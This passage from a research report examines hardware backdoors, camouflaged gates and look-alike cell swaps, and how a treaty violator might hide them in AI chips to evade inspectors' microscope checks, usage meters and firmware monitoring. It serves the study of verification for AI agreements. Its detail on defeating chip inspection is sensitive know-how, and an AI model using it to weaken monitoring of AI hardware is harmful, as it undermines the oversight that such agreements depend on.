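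The CFB disguise may also be less convincing than the software's result suggests. According to the changes that Hoffmann and Paar list, the visible design puts the combined result in the plaintext register but transmits the output register, which still holds the value from before the plaintext was added, so it would never send the encrypted message. An analyst who traced the data through the design would probably notice.

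### Hiding a backdoor

Hoffmann and Paar argue that camouflage, which researchers had treated as purely defensive, can equally serve a malicious designer, since defenders and malicious designers both want the analyst to recover the wrong netlist. In one of their scenarios, the person deceived is an inspector who examines foreign infrastructure equipment before a country deploys it, a role close to a treaty inspector's.

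The Evil Twin backdoor leaks the user's secret key through the initialisation vector (IV), a number that CBC mode needs to encrypt the first block. The coprocessor should generate the IV at random for each new key and transmit it openly. The altered chip instead encrypts the user's key with a second key that is mostly zeros and sends the result as the IV, which still looks random. Someone who knows about the backdoor and intercepts a message can try every possible second key until one leads to a sensible decryption.

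The designer chooses how many bits of the second key are random. With more random bits, the IVs take longer to repeat, but the key is harder to recover:

| Random bits | IVs before a repeat is likely, for one user key | Average decryptions needed to recover the user's key |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 256 | About 65,000 |
| 32 | About 65,000 | About 4.3 billion |
| 64 | About 4.3 billion | About 18 billion billion |

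Hoffmann and Paar implemented the 16-bit version, which a tester could expose by loading the same key a few hundred times. Their argument that the backdoor would stay hidden depends on the longer versions. They estimate that recovering a key from the 32-bit version would take minutes on a desktop computer, and they think an unsuspecting inspector would not collect 65,000 IVs for a single key.

Hoffmann and Paar also argue that existing netlist analysis tools cannot find the backdoor. Those tools look for suspicious circuitry, but Evil Twin adds none. It ignores some of the logic in a harmless design, so the recovered netlist is harmless. The argument is sound if the camouflaged gates pass for ordinary ones. Hoffmann and Paar based this assumption on Shakya and colleagues' images, but Farheen and colleagues' later results suggest that software can sometimes tell real contacts from dummies.

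A random search is very unlikely to find the altered gates, because there are only a few among the coprocessor's roughly 10,000 logic cells, not counting flip-flops. But the state machine and bus controller together contain fewer than 100 logic cells, so an inspector who suspected the control logic could cut into all of them. A large commercial chip has many more controllers, so choosing where to cut would be harder.

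### Disguising arithmetic

Doppelganger misleads an analyst about the control logic but leaves the rest of the chip unchanged, and Hoffmann and Paar acknowledge that the analyst can still identify those other parts correctly. The encryption mode CBC can pass for CFB because both use the same AES block and registers in a different order. Making a chip look like a design with different parts would require another method.

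Registers are particularly hard to disguise. Paar's 2022 lecture *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans* describes DANA, a tool that groups flip-flops into registers without considering what the logic between them computes. On OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, DANA found registers whose sizes and connections revealed blocks for AES and SHA-256, two standard cryptographic functions. Dummy inputs could add false connections between registers, but the false design would still need a purpose for those registers.

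Researchers at the University of Florida have tried to disguise whole blocks of logic, including arithmetic circuits. *Designing with Deception* (Fan, Koblah and Forte, 2025) gives the example of a half adder, which adds two bits, disguised as a full adder, which adds three. Some of the half adder's gates have a dummy input for the third bit. Dummy inputs can only add apparent connections, so the actual circuit has to fit inside the one it imitates, and a full adder can't be disguised as a half adder this way.

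Their machine-learning method blends two circuits and then corrects the result with covert gates. It handled blocks of up to about 200 nodes (roughly, gates) and added between 8% and 40% to the area. The disguise was weak against a classifier, software trained to recognise what a piece of logic does. In 16 of 20 settings, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was higher for the true function than for the decoy. The circuits did better against the SAT attack, which solved four of eight test cases in under three hours and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

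*Scalable IP Mimicry* (Fan, Rushevich and colleagues, 2025) introduced a later method that matches the gates of the real circuit to those of the decoy layer by layer. In the largest test, the method disguised a multiplier with 45,740 nodes as a circuit for calculating logarithms. The classifier's F1 score was 0.63 for the decoy and 0.33 for the true function. The disguise added an estimated 28% to the area and 8% to the delay, and the multiplier still computed correctly. Another method added only 14% to the area but reproduced the multiplier with just 93.2% accuracy, which would be unacceptable in most computing.

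The results suggest that arithmetic can be disguised, though this takes much more area than disguising a few control signals. The team estimated the area by counting gates and did not produce a physical layout. The disguise fooled a classifier two-thirds of the time, but an inspector would be much harder to fool because they can study the netlist by hand and question what each block is for.

The disguise works best when a small block imitates a larger one. In *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging*, Fan, Koblah and Forte (2026) made the substitution tables of two older or simpler ciphers look like the larger AES table. The classifier's F1 score for the decoy was between 0.84 and 0.95, and the area increased by only 2% to 11%. They also simulated an attacker who measures a chip's power use to work out its key. When they disguised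 a table from the cipher PRESENT as one from DES, the attacker analysed the measurements for the wrong cipher and did no better than guessing.

All three papers rely on covert gates, which *Designing with Deception* calls the state of the art because no published work has broken them. Forte is one of the inventors of covert gates, so an independent test on a working chip would be much stronger evidence.

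### Decoys without camouflaged gates

A designer can also mislead an analyst who has recovered the correct netlist. *Hardware Honeypot* (Brunner, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adds a decoy state machine with the features that analysis software searches for, and redesigns the real one to lack some of them. In tests on open-source designs, including a 32-bit processor, the software either selected the decoy over the real state machine or failed to identify the real one completely.

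Such a decoy would pass any comparison of images with the declared layout, as would a backdoor drawn in that layout. But the layout also contains the real state machine. Brunner and colleagues assume that the analyst has no specification and cannot simulate the design. An inspector with the declared layout could simulate it and see which state machine controls the chip.

### Running the chip

An ordinary test will expose a disguise that changes a chip's main function. If the declared layout describes a circuit that calculates logarithms but the chip returns a product, the inspector needs only a few inputs to find out. Encrypting a single block would expose the CBC coprocessor disguised as CFB, unless the plaintext was all zeros, when both modes give the same first block. Hoffmann and Paar accept that running the chip can reveal such a mismatch, although a reverse engineer, unlike an inspector,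 would still have to find the gates responsible.

Evil Twin is more dangerous because its encrypted messages are correct and only a supposedly random number is wrong. The inspector can't predict that number, so there is no expected value to compare it with.

The backdoor does delay the IV, because the chip has to perform a full encryption before sending it. Paar lists precise timing and repeated IVs as possible ways to detect the backdoor without opening the chip, though he notes that a tester would look for repeats only if they expected this particular backdoor. Hoffmann and Paar add that a designer could hide the delay behind random pauses, which some chips already use to hinder other attacks. They assume that the analyst has no trusted reference for comparison, but a treaty inspector could simulate the declared layout to calculate how long each operation should take, and could ask the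 designer to justify any random pauses.

Scan chains are a more serious threat to Doppelganger. In the four-state example, a tester could load state A, run the chip for one clock cycle and see it move to C instead of B. Hoffmann and Paar say the designer must block access to the scan chains or leave the altered parts out of them. No attack on Doppelganger itself appears to have been published, but Doppelganger would fail if an analyst could identify the particular camouflaged gates it uses.

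## How often does comparing images with a declared layout miss a change?

Doppelganger depends on specially made camouflaged cells. A cheater could instead manufacture an ordinary library cell where the declared layout shows a different one. The two cells normally have different shapes, so comparing the images with the layout should reveal the swap. In the most detailed public test, analysts missed 3 of 40 changes made at random positions. Later work on the same images suggests that a cheater who chose the cells carefully could get almost every swap past the same inspection.

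### Forty changes in four chips

Walendy, e7p and Becker note in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that the industry knows this kind of comparison fairly well, but that comprehensive public case studies were lacking. Puschner, Moos and colleagues reported one in 2023 in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, using four research chips made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. A red team introduced changes, and a blue team searched for them without knowing where they were.

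Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not alter the finished chips. Thorben Moos, who had designed them during his PhD, altered the design files instead. This has the same effect on the comparison, since the chip no longer matches its file either way.

Each file had ten changes. In four places, the chip contains a logic cell where the altered file shows filler, as if someone had added logic during manufacture. In the other six, the file shows a different logic cell of the same size. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells on the four chips.

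The blue team milled each chip down from the back, etched away silicon with choline hydroxide and photographed the exposed underside of the cells with an SEM.

Software then laid the design file over the mosaic of images, correcting for the mirroring in a view from the back and for stitching errors that had stretched the mosaic into a slight trapezoid. It then cut out the image of each cell. Where the file showed filler, the software checked for contacts, which filler cells lack. Where the file showed logic, it compared the image with a template, which was the image of another cell with the same label. If two kinds of cell were too alike to tell apart this way, it compared only their contacts.

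| Process | Cells | Area | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Microscope time | Software time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

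The blue team found every added cell. All three false negatives were swapped cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck or hair on the 28-nanometre chip can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expect better results from a clean room and microscopes designed for photographing chips. Walendy and colleagues say that ordinary computers can handle the analysis, although the imaging requires advanced laboratory equipment.

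### Small samples and small chips

Each chip had only six swaps, so 37 out of 40 is not a reliable detection rate for this method. Three misses in six attempts are consistent with a true miss rate from about 12% to 88%. Detecting all 18 swaps on the three older chips is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 15%.

The chips were also tiny. The 28-nanometre chip took about 37 hours of microscope time per square millimetre. A large AI processor covers around 800 square millimetres, so one microscope would take more than three years to photograph it at that speed. An inspectorate could run many microscopes at once or buy faster ones, but the smaller features of an AI chip would also require finer images. Checking 360 false alarms by eye is easy, but at the 28-nanometre chip's rate of roughly one per 4,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000, which would be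 a large project to check.

The test covered only the cells, so it could not have caught a change to the wiring above them, such as a dummy via between two metal layers.

It also compared the chip's cells with one another instead of with drawings of what each cell should contain. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, provides only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label. If someone deliberately labeled every XOR cell on a chip as XNOR, each cell would match its template because the template would be wrong in the same way. An inspector can avoid this by working out the expected pattern from the cell library's drawings.

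### Ordinary cells that look alike

The three misses could have resulted from poor images or from cells that really look the same. An inspectorate would need to know which, because paying for better images would only solve the first problem. Dorschel and colleagues, including three members of the original team, reanalysed the images to find out.

They concentrated on the contacts (which they call vias), because these show up from the back as bright spots. The only other feature the images show consistently is the insulating material in the trenches between transistors.

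A single picture of a cell may contain dust, or a contact may be too faint to see. Dorschel and colleagues therefore took 50 random copies of each type of cell, lined them up and kept only the contacts that appeared in more than half of them. If a real contact shows up in 80% of copies, the chance that this method drops it is about one in 500,000. A person then checked each resulting pattern and had to correct fewer than 10% of them.

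The next step was to compare the patterns of every two cell types that had the same width but different functions. (A wider or narrower cell would not fit in the same space.) The software slid one pattern over the other to find the best alignment and counted two contacts as matching if they lay within half the process's minimum feature spacing. The similarity score is:

score = matching contacts ÷ all contacts

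In one example, 12 of 16 contacts match, so the score is 0.75. Subtracting the score from 1 gives a distance, which is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 when nothing matches. The table lists both the score and the distance.

| Process | Average similarity | Average distance | Pairs at distance 0 | Functions of those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0.373 | 0.627 | None | – |
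| 40 nm | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 | Four of inverter and buffer, one of XOR and XNOR |

Most cells are easy to tell apart, but some ordinary library cells form look-alike pairs, which have different functions but look the same in the images used. In every pair at distance 0, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. These pairs are useful to an attacker because inverting one signal in the right place can defeat a security check.

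The evidence for some of these pairs is limited. One of the buffers in the 28-nanometre pairs appears only once on the chip, and the 40-nanometre cell that supplies a constant 0 appears only twice, so there was little or nothing to average. Other pairs are much better supported, such as the matching XOR and XNOR cells at 90 nanometres, which have 3,106 and 5,192 copies.

Look-alike cells are also rare. The nine cell types in the five 28-nanometre pairs account for about 9,600 cells, or 0.7% of that chip. An inspector who knew the pairs in advance would know which cells needed a different kind of check.

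### How many swaps get through

Dorschel and colleagues also used their averaged patterns to search for swapped cells. The original software flagged cells that fitted their labels badly. The new method flags cells that fit another label clearly better, so a stray speck of dust is less likely to cause a false alarm.

The new method found all 24 original swaps, including the three that the blue team had missed. Those three were therefore not look-alike pairs. The images contained enough information to detect them, but the first software failed to use it.

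For swapped cells, the number of false alarms fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres and from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres. At 65 nanometres it rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as contacts. The original template method worked better on those images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

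The new analysis ran on a laptop. For the 28-nanometre chip, finding the contacts took about 20 hours and everything else took a few more, including two to four hours of manual checking.

A much harder test came next. For each process, the researchers took the ten most similar pairs and treated every copy of each cell as if it were a swapped copy of the other. The proportion that the software accepted as genuine is the false-negative rate for that pair:

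- At 90 nanometres, the software could not separate the most similar pair, but it caught nearly all swaps among the other nine.
- At 65 nanometres, it missed about 20% or fewer for eight of the pairs and about half for the other two.
- At 40 nanometres, it could not separate the two constant cells, and it also struggled with the eighth pair and, to a lesser degree, the tenth.
- At 28 nanometres, it missed most swaps in the five look-alike pairs and did far better on the rest.

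So the false-negative rate depends mainly on how someone chooses the cells to swap. Inspection usually detects a random swap, but someone who has studied the library can pick a pair that it almost never detects.

### Why sharper images would not help

A sharper image locates contacts more precisely, but if two cells have their contacts in exactly the same places, no software can tell them apart by contact pattern, even with perfect images. Dorschel and colleagues had already removed most of the noise by averaging, and the look-alike pairs remained.

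The two cells must still differ somewhere, since they are ordinary cells that compute different things. For instance, a buffer is usually two inverters in series, while a stronger inverter can use the same number of transistors in parallel. The contacts could be in the same positions in both cells while the connections between them differ, and these images do not reliably show those connections.

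Photographing features other than the contacts might therefore reveal changes that sharper images of the contacts would miss. Dorschel and colleagues think the lowest metal layer might distinguish an inverter from a similar-looking NOR gate at 40 nanometres, but they expect it to show little or no difference between the XOR and XNOR cells at 90 nanometres. They accept that imaging the doping could distinguish some pairs. The trenches between transistors also differ slightly in some of the look-alike pairs, though it is unclear whether those differences would be visible in a single noisy image.

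The study did not properly test any of these alternatives. An inspector with the library's full drawings could at least look up where two cells differ and choose an imaging method to suit, but someone with only the public dataset cannot.

### A processor that ignores its own security checks

To test whether such swaps could do serious harm, Dorschel and colleagues altered Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor core. Processors normally stop ordinary programs from reading protected memory or changing critical settings, using a small block of logic that checks whether the current program has enough privilege.

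Three swaps between XNOR and XOR cells in a 65-nanometre version made this block always output yes. In a 28-nanometre version, two swaps between inverters and buffers had the same effect. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the checks on the processor's start-up software. The replacement cells connected to the existing wires in the same places, so nothing else in the layout had to change.

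The researchers produced complete layouts that passed the usual design checks, and they simulated the processor's timing, but they did not manufacture either version. The layouts used the same cell libraries as the four research chips, so the researchers used existing images of those cells to judge what an inspector would see.

The case is convincing at 28 nanometres, where the inverter and buffer can have identical contacts, but weaker at 65 nanometres, where the library has no identical pair. The software missed about half of the swaps between one very similar XOR and XNOR pair in the 65-nanometre library. If the three Ibex swaps used that pair, and each had an independent 50% chance of detection, an inspector would find at least one seven times out of eight.

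The alteration would also become apparent in use as soon as the processor let an ordinary program perform a forbidden operation. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a version with a secret trigger would need significantly more swaps. That makes the attacker's task harder, but the swaps remain just as hard to see.

### Leaving out the look-alikes

A designer can remove the problem by not using the cells that resemble one another. Dorschel and colleagues laid out the 28-nanometre Ibex again without the nine cell types in its look-alike pairs. Each type comes in eight variants, so they gave the design software 72 cells to avoid. It built the same functions from other cells, at almost no cost:

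| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Area | 0.013% |
| Timing | 0.047% |
| Power | 0.022% |

An attacker can still put one of the excluded library cells in the chip, but the layout no longer contains a cell it could be mistaken for, so the swap becomes visible.

These overhead figures come from one small processor with a target speed of 50 megahertz. AI chips run at well over 1,000 megahertz, and their designers rely heavily on inverters and buffers of particular strengths to keep signals on time. The overhead could be higher for those chips, but it would have to be far higher to matter. A treaty could adopt this remedy by restricting which cell libraries a declared chip may use.

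### An honest designer and a limited attacker

The remedy relies on Dorschel and colleagues' assumption that the designer wants the inspection to succeed. In their scenario, the finished design is trustworthy and the attacker interferes later, perhaps by tampering with the file on its way to the foundry. The attacker can only replace one library cell with another, and can't alter the doping or anything else in the manufacturing process.

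A state that cheats on its own chip has far more freedom. It can place look-alike cells in the declared layout wherever a swap would be useful. It could also commission a cell library with more look-alike pairs than a commercial one, or combine swaps with dummy contacts.

Dorschel and colleagues say that against an essentially unrestricted attacker, "no practical defenses are feasible". They offer this as a reason for narrowing their study and did not test it. The claim also concerns a guarantee against every possible change, whereas a treaty inspector may need to find only one, so it is not decisive for a treaty. But neither experiment measured how well an inspector would do against an opponent this capable.

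### Would newer chips be harder to inspect?

Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as transistors shrink, because tighter packing forces cells into more regular patterns and leaves fewer ways for them to differ. This is plausible, but the data are limited. The average similarity barely changed between 90 and 40 nanometres, then rose sharply in the only 28-nanometre library they examined, which could be the start of a trend or a peculiarity of that library. They also cite a study of a 55-nanometre library that found no indistinguishable pairs, although many of its cells looked similar.

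No published experiment appears to have measured how often this kind of comparison misses a change in a chip made at 7 nanometres or below. The closest work shows only that analysts can prepare and photograph such chips.

DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) describe a way to remove the layers of an entire 10-nanometre chip from the back in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*. They thin the silicon to less than 5 micrometres and use voltage contrast to locate the wells. They then use a gas to remove the remaining silicon, including the transistors' fins, while leaving the insulating trenches in place. An analyst using this method has to record anything of interest in the fins before this last step.

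X-rays can image smaller features without removing the chip's layers. Fattaruso, in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, describes an X-ray method with a resolution of 4 nanometres, which researchers used on a commercial chip from a 7-nanometre process. It maps the metal connections as well as the transistors, so it might distinguish cells that look identical from the back. One 3D image took 40 hours of data collection, which improvements could in theory cut to an hour. The method also needs a particle accelerator to produce the X-rays.

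Backside power delivery, which moves the power wires underneath the transistors, could make chips harder to inspect from the back. The chips that Puschner and colleagues examined had all their wiring on the front, so the back was bare silicon. An analyst who thins a chip with backside power delivery from behind reaches metal before any cells.

Backside power delivery is spreading quickly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that all the leading foundries plan to offer it at 2 nanometres and below. Intel is already shipping it in its 18A process, according to the newsletter article *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026). TSMC's version, A16, is aimed first at AI and other high-performance chips. International Business Times' *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process* reported in August 2026 that mass production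 should begin in the last quarter of the year.

The power wires obstruct SEM imaging but probably don't prevent it. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes failure analysts removing the backside metal from a 2-nanometre chip to reach the transistor layer. They were investigating faults, which often requires exposing only a small area. An inspector would have to photograph the metal first, because a broken power connection could also change what a cell does, and then remove it evenly across the whole chip.

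Backside power interferes more with methods that use light. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* explains that laser voltage probing will no longer work because the backside metal blocks the view of the transistors. Engineers are redeveloping electron-beam probing as a replacement, but it needs a direct line of sight to the wire or cell. An ion beam can cut an access hole, but a typical high-performance chip has more than ten layers of wiring on the front, which leave few places for one. An inspector who cannot tell two look-alike cells apart in an image would therefore also find it harder to watch them switch.

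## What would a treaty violator need to hide in an AI chip?

Swapped cells, dummy contacts and altered doping are hardest to find when a cheater changes only a few gates. How many gates a cheater must change depends on what the treaty requires of chips. No AI agreement in force appears to let inspectors take chips apart, but several research groups have proposed rules that would involve checking chips.

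### What proposed agreements would require

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, outlines a hypothetical agreement under which each state would report the location of the advanced AI chips on its territory and ensure that they keep certain design features, including a unique identifier. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random, ask to see those chips and check them for tampering. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If the world had 2.5 billion chips, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 a year for a 90% chance of detecting such a violation. With 4 million chips, which is closer to recent numbers, the same method gives about 920 chips a year for a violation involving 10,000. He also notes that nuclear arms control has no obvious equivalent to checking computer hardware.

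*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors check chip designs for backdoors and confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match the design. It also lists features that a treaty might require, such as location reporting. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes factory inspections to check that new chips comply with any agreed hardware rules.

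*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would ban large AI training runs. States would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to stay in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

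*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), contains the proposal closest to a microscope inspection. Inspectors would delayer and image a random sample of chips, compare the images with the claimed layout, and confirm that the layout matches the claimed netlist with no analog circuits added. If they didn't trust the designer, they would also have to search the claimed design for backdoors. Baker and colleagues describe all these steps as technically challenging or ambitious.

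These proposals raise three questions about a chip: whether it is an AI accelerator (a processor specialised for AI), whether it stays within a limit on performance or networking, and whether a required monitoring feature works as declared. Depending on the question, a violator might have to disguise a large part of the chip or only a few gates.

### Passing off an AI accelerator as something else

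The draft treaty gives states a reason to disguise AI accelerators as ordinary processors. It would let member states trade advanced chips other than AI accelerators among themselves without restriction, so a disguised accelerator could escape tracking.

An AI accelerator spends most of its effort multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. The circuit that does this is a multiply-accumulate unit, and each multiplication and addition together count as two operations. Suppose a chip runs at 1.8 GHz, or 1.8 billion cycles a second, and each unit completes one multiply-accumulate per cycle. To perform 10^15 operations a second, the chip needs:

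10^15 ÷ (2 × 1.8 × 10^9) ≈ 278,000 units

This is close to a real product, the H100, which Scher and colleagues rate at 989 trillion operations a second. Reaching that rate at the same clock speed would take about 275,000 units.

A state could probably accept the overhead of camouflaging all of the units. The table is based on units that occupy 80 square millimetres, a tenth of a large AI chip, and applies the overheads that researchers have reported for three techniques. Camouflaged gates are slower, so the chip also needs more units to maintain 10^15 operations a second.

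| Technique | Reported overhead | Clock speed | Units needed | Area of the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.80 GHz | 278,000 | 80 mm² |
| Covert gates that make a multiplier look like a logarithm circuit | 28% area, 8% delay | 1.67 GHz | 300,000 | 111 mm² |
| Decoy wires on every gate | 33% area, 19% delay | 1.51 GHz | 331,000 | 127 mm² |
| Dummy-contact cells throughout | 4× area, 1.6× delay | 1.13 GHz | 444,000 | 512 mm² |

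These figures are rough because the overheads come from simulations and older processes, and the last row treats every gate as a NAND gate. Still, dummy-contact cells look impractical because they would make the chip larger than a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure (about 858 square millimetres). The other two techniques would enlarge an 800-square-millimetre chip by only 4% to 6%.

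The bigger problem for the violator is that camouflage hides what a gate computes but not how much space it takes up or how often it recurs. An inspector might mistake every multiplier for a logarithm circuit but would still find 300,000 of them suspicious. The repetition also makes the disguise easier to break. If every copy contains the same dummy contacts, the inspector can cut into any one of them, or average the images of thousands to remove noise. The violator could disguise each copy differently, but would then lose the savings from designing a unit once and reusing it.

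The units also need data, so an accelerator has large blocks of memory and fast connections to more memory outside the chip. Scher and colleagues accept that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside, but say that current AI chips stand out for their specialised matrix-multiplication circuits and large high-bandwidth memory. This memory, of which an H100 has 80 gigabytes, comes in stacks beside the processor in the same package, so an inspector can see the stacks before delayering anything.

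A violator would have a better cover story if it admitted that the chip has multipliers and lied about their purpose, since graphics and scientific simulation need them too. This would work against a treaty that covers only chips designed for AI. It would be much less useful under the draft by Scher and colleagues, who say there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips. Their monitoring rule therefore covers any group of chips that someone could configure for AI, if the group has enough computing power.

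### Exceeding a limit on performance or networking

A violator might instead declare an AI accelerator but understate what it can do. Scher and colleagues use a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × length in bits of the numbers multiplied

An H100 working with 16-bit numbers scores 989 × 16, or 15,824.

Images can show an inspector how many units a chip has and how long their numbers are, but not how fast the clock runs. The example chip would do half as much work at 0.9 GHz but look identical in images, so a violator could misstate the clock speed without camouflaging anything. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the clock speed through the chip's electromagnetic emissions, or estimating it more roughly by comparing the chip's performance with that of known chips. However, a chip might run slowly during the test and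 speed up afterwards.

A state could benefit from understating a chip's performance. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, the limit their draft treaty sets on training runs. If the chips were secretly twice as fast, a state could reach that limit in one year on unmonitored hardware.

How easily a violator could evade a networking limit depends on how the treaty enforces it. If the treaty bans fast links on a chip, a hidden link would need transmitters, receivers and connections through the package, all of which take up visible space. But Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that have fast links and use them only with a fixed set of other chips, perhaps 128. The chip's logic enforces this restriction, and altering a few gates might be enough to remove it.

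They also describe a version that does not rely on the chip's logic. The operator arranges the chips in small groups with slow connections between the groups, and inspectors check the network equipment and watch it with cameras. Camouflage inside a chip can't change the cabling between the groups.

### Weakening a monitoring feature

A monitoring feature condenses a lot of activity into a small result, such as a key, a count or a decision to allow a program to run. A cheater can leave the rest of the chip alone and interfere only where the chip produces that result.

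Scher and Thiergart warn that if a chip signs its location reports with a secret key, anyone who extracts the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A state could instead weaken the chip's key generator enough to guess the key, though each key would look random on its own. Becker and colleagues' altered random-number generator shows that this might require changing only a few transistors.

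Inspectors might be able to detect the weakness by looking for duplicate keys across many chips. If every chip has the same alteration and only 32 bits of each key are unknown, there are 4.3 billion possible keys. Among about 77,000 chips, two would probably share a key, and 4 million chips would have roughly 1,900 matching pairs. Inspectors wouldn't have to open any chips to find duplicates, because each secret key has a matching public key that they need anyway to check signatures. With 64 unknown bits, duplicates would be very unlikely, but the state would have to do far more work to guess each key.

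A usage meter counts a chip's operations or the workloads it has certified, so that the owner can't leave any out. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping this count in storage that only allows it to increase. If the signal that advances the counter sometimes fails to reach it, the chip works normally but the count is too low. An inspector could detect a constant undercount by running a workload of known size or comparing the count with the chip's power use. To avoid detection, a violator would want the meter to miss operations only at certain times, which requires extra logic.

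An access check, such as a licence check, is also vulnerable. Dorschel and colleagues made the Ibex processor approve every request by swapping only two or three cells. But an inspector could expose such a change to a licence check by presenting an invalid licence, so the cheater would again need something more complicated, such as a secret trigger.

Even a monitoring circuit with no altered gates could be useless if it has no effect on the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues raise this concern about the root of trust, the component on which a chip's other security features depend. Inspectors would have to confirm that it is properly connected and not a decoy. The paper also suggests saving time by scanning only certain parts of a chip, such as a known security module. Such a scan could miss a dummy via just outside the module that disconnects it from the circuits it should control.

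A chip could also pass its tests when new and change later. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) proposes tampering that makes multiply-accumulate units wear out early and cause errors after the chip has passed factory tests. The assumed attacker is a foundry or design supplier that wants to harm the chip's buyer. A treaty violator would not want to damage its own multipliers, but might want a monitoring circuit to fail after a year. The method has not been tested on such a circuit, and inspectors could look for failures by retesting older chips.

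### Hiding without camouflage

A violator may not need camouflage, because images don't clearly show some of a chip's ordinary settings, such as which units are switched off. Chip makers often include more units than a product uses, which lets them switch off faulty ones and still sell the chip. They can also sell one design at several performance levels by disabling different numbers of units.

Suppose a maker declares that half of a chip's 278,000 multiply-accumulate units are permanently off. Images will show all 278,000 and match the layout. The inspector needs to know whether anyone can switch the disabled half back on, which may depend on fuses or firmware. A fuse is a tiny element that an electrical pulse changes permanently, so it can record a setting that nobody can reverse. But the logic that reads the fuse might have a way to override that setting. Firmware, the low-level software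 that starts and controls the chip, is usually easier to change. A state could install compliant firmware for the inspection and replace it afterwards.

Some proposed limits would depend on firmware. Scher and Thiergart give the example of firmware that blocks training a model across more than 16 processors, but say such restrictions could be very difficult to make robust on existing hardware.

The usual defence is secure boot, in which a chip checks that its firmware has an approved signature before running it. Baker and colleagues point out that the firmware is then checking itself, so malicious firmware could hide its own faults. They suggest that inspectors may have to delayer and scan the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part that stores the first program the chip runs.

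A violator could also put a deliberate security flaw in the declared design and make it look like an ordinary mistake. Security flaws in chips are common. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in certain security technologies from Intel and AMD. They also note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security components in 2020. If inspectors found the deliberate flaw, the state could call it an accident and promise to fix it. A dummy contact would be much harder to explain that way.

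### Reading stored bits with a microscope

Some kinds of stored data can be read with an SEM. In mask ROM, the manufacturer sets each bit permanently when making the chip. The bits may be encoded in the contacts, the metal or the doped regions. Analysts have long been able to read them under a microscope, even when only the doping differs, though that case requires a selective etch first. An inspector could therefore check start-up code in mask ROM against a declared copy.

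Flash memory is harder to read because its bits are electric charges trapped inside transistors. In *Direct charge measurement in Floating Gate transistors of Flash EEPROM*, Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods read these bits using passive voltage contrast. They removed the silicon from the back of a microcontroller but left the thin insulation around the charges intact. Cells holding a 0 then looked darker than cells holding a 1.

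Each image took about 9.5 seconds and covered 640 bytes. At that speed, imaging the microcontroller's entire 32-kilobyte memory would take less than 10 minutes. A megabyte would take more than four hours, so it makes sense to concentrate on the first program to run.

The electron beam gradually destroys the data. In the microcontroller, the team could combine about 50 quick scans into a clear image, but after several such images every cell looked dark. They also read a smart card with smaller memory cells, where the difference between cells disappeared after about 40 scans. The two chips were made on 350 and 210 nanometre processes, far coarser than those used for AI chips. Courbon and colleagues say that a memory cell holds up to 100,000 electrons in old chips but fewer than 1,000 in modern ones, so newer memory should be harder to read.

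The most advanced processors generally keep their firmware in a separate flash chip. An inspector could read that chip electrically, but its control circuits might return false data. Imaging the stored charges directly would avoid this problem, but it destroys the memory chip and shows only what the chip held at that moment. Other chips in the data centre could hold different firmware. Courbon and colleagues did not test fuses. Data in a processor's working memory disappears when the power goes off.

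### What cheating would cost

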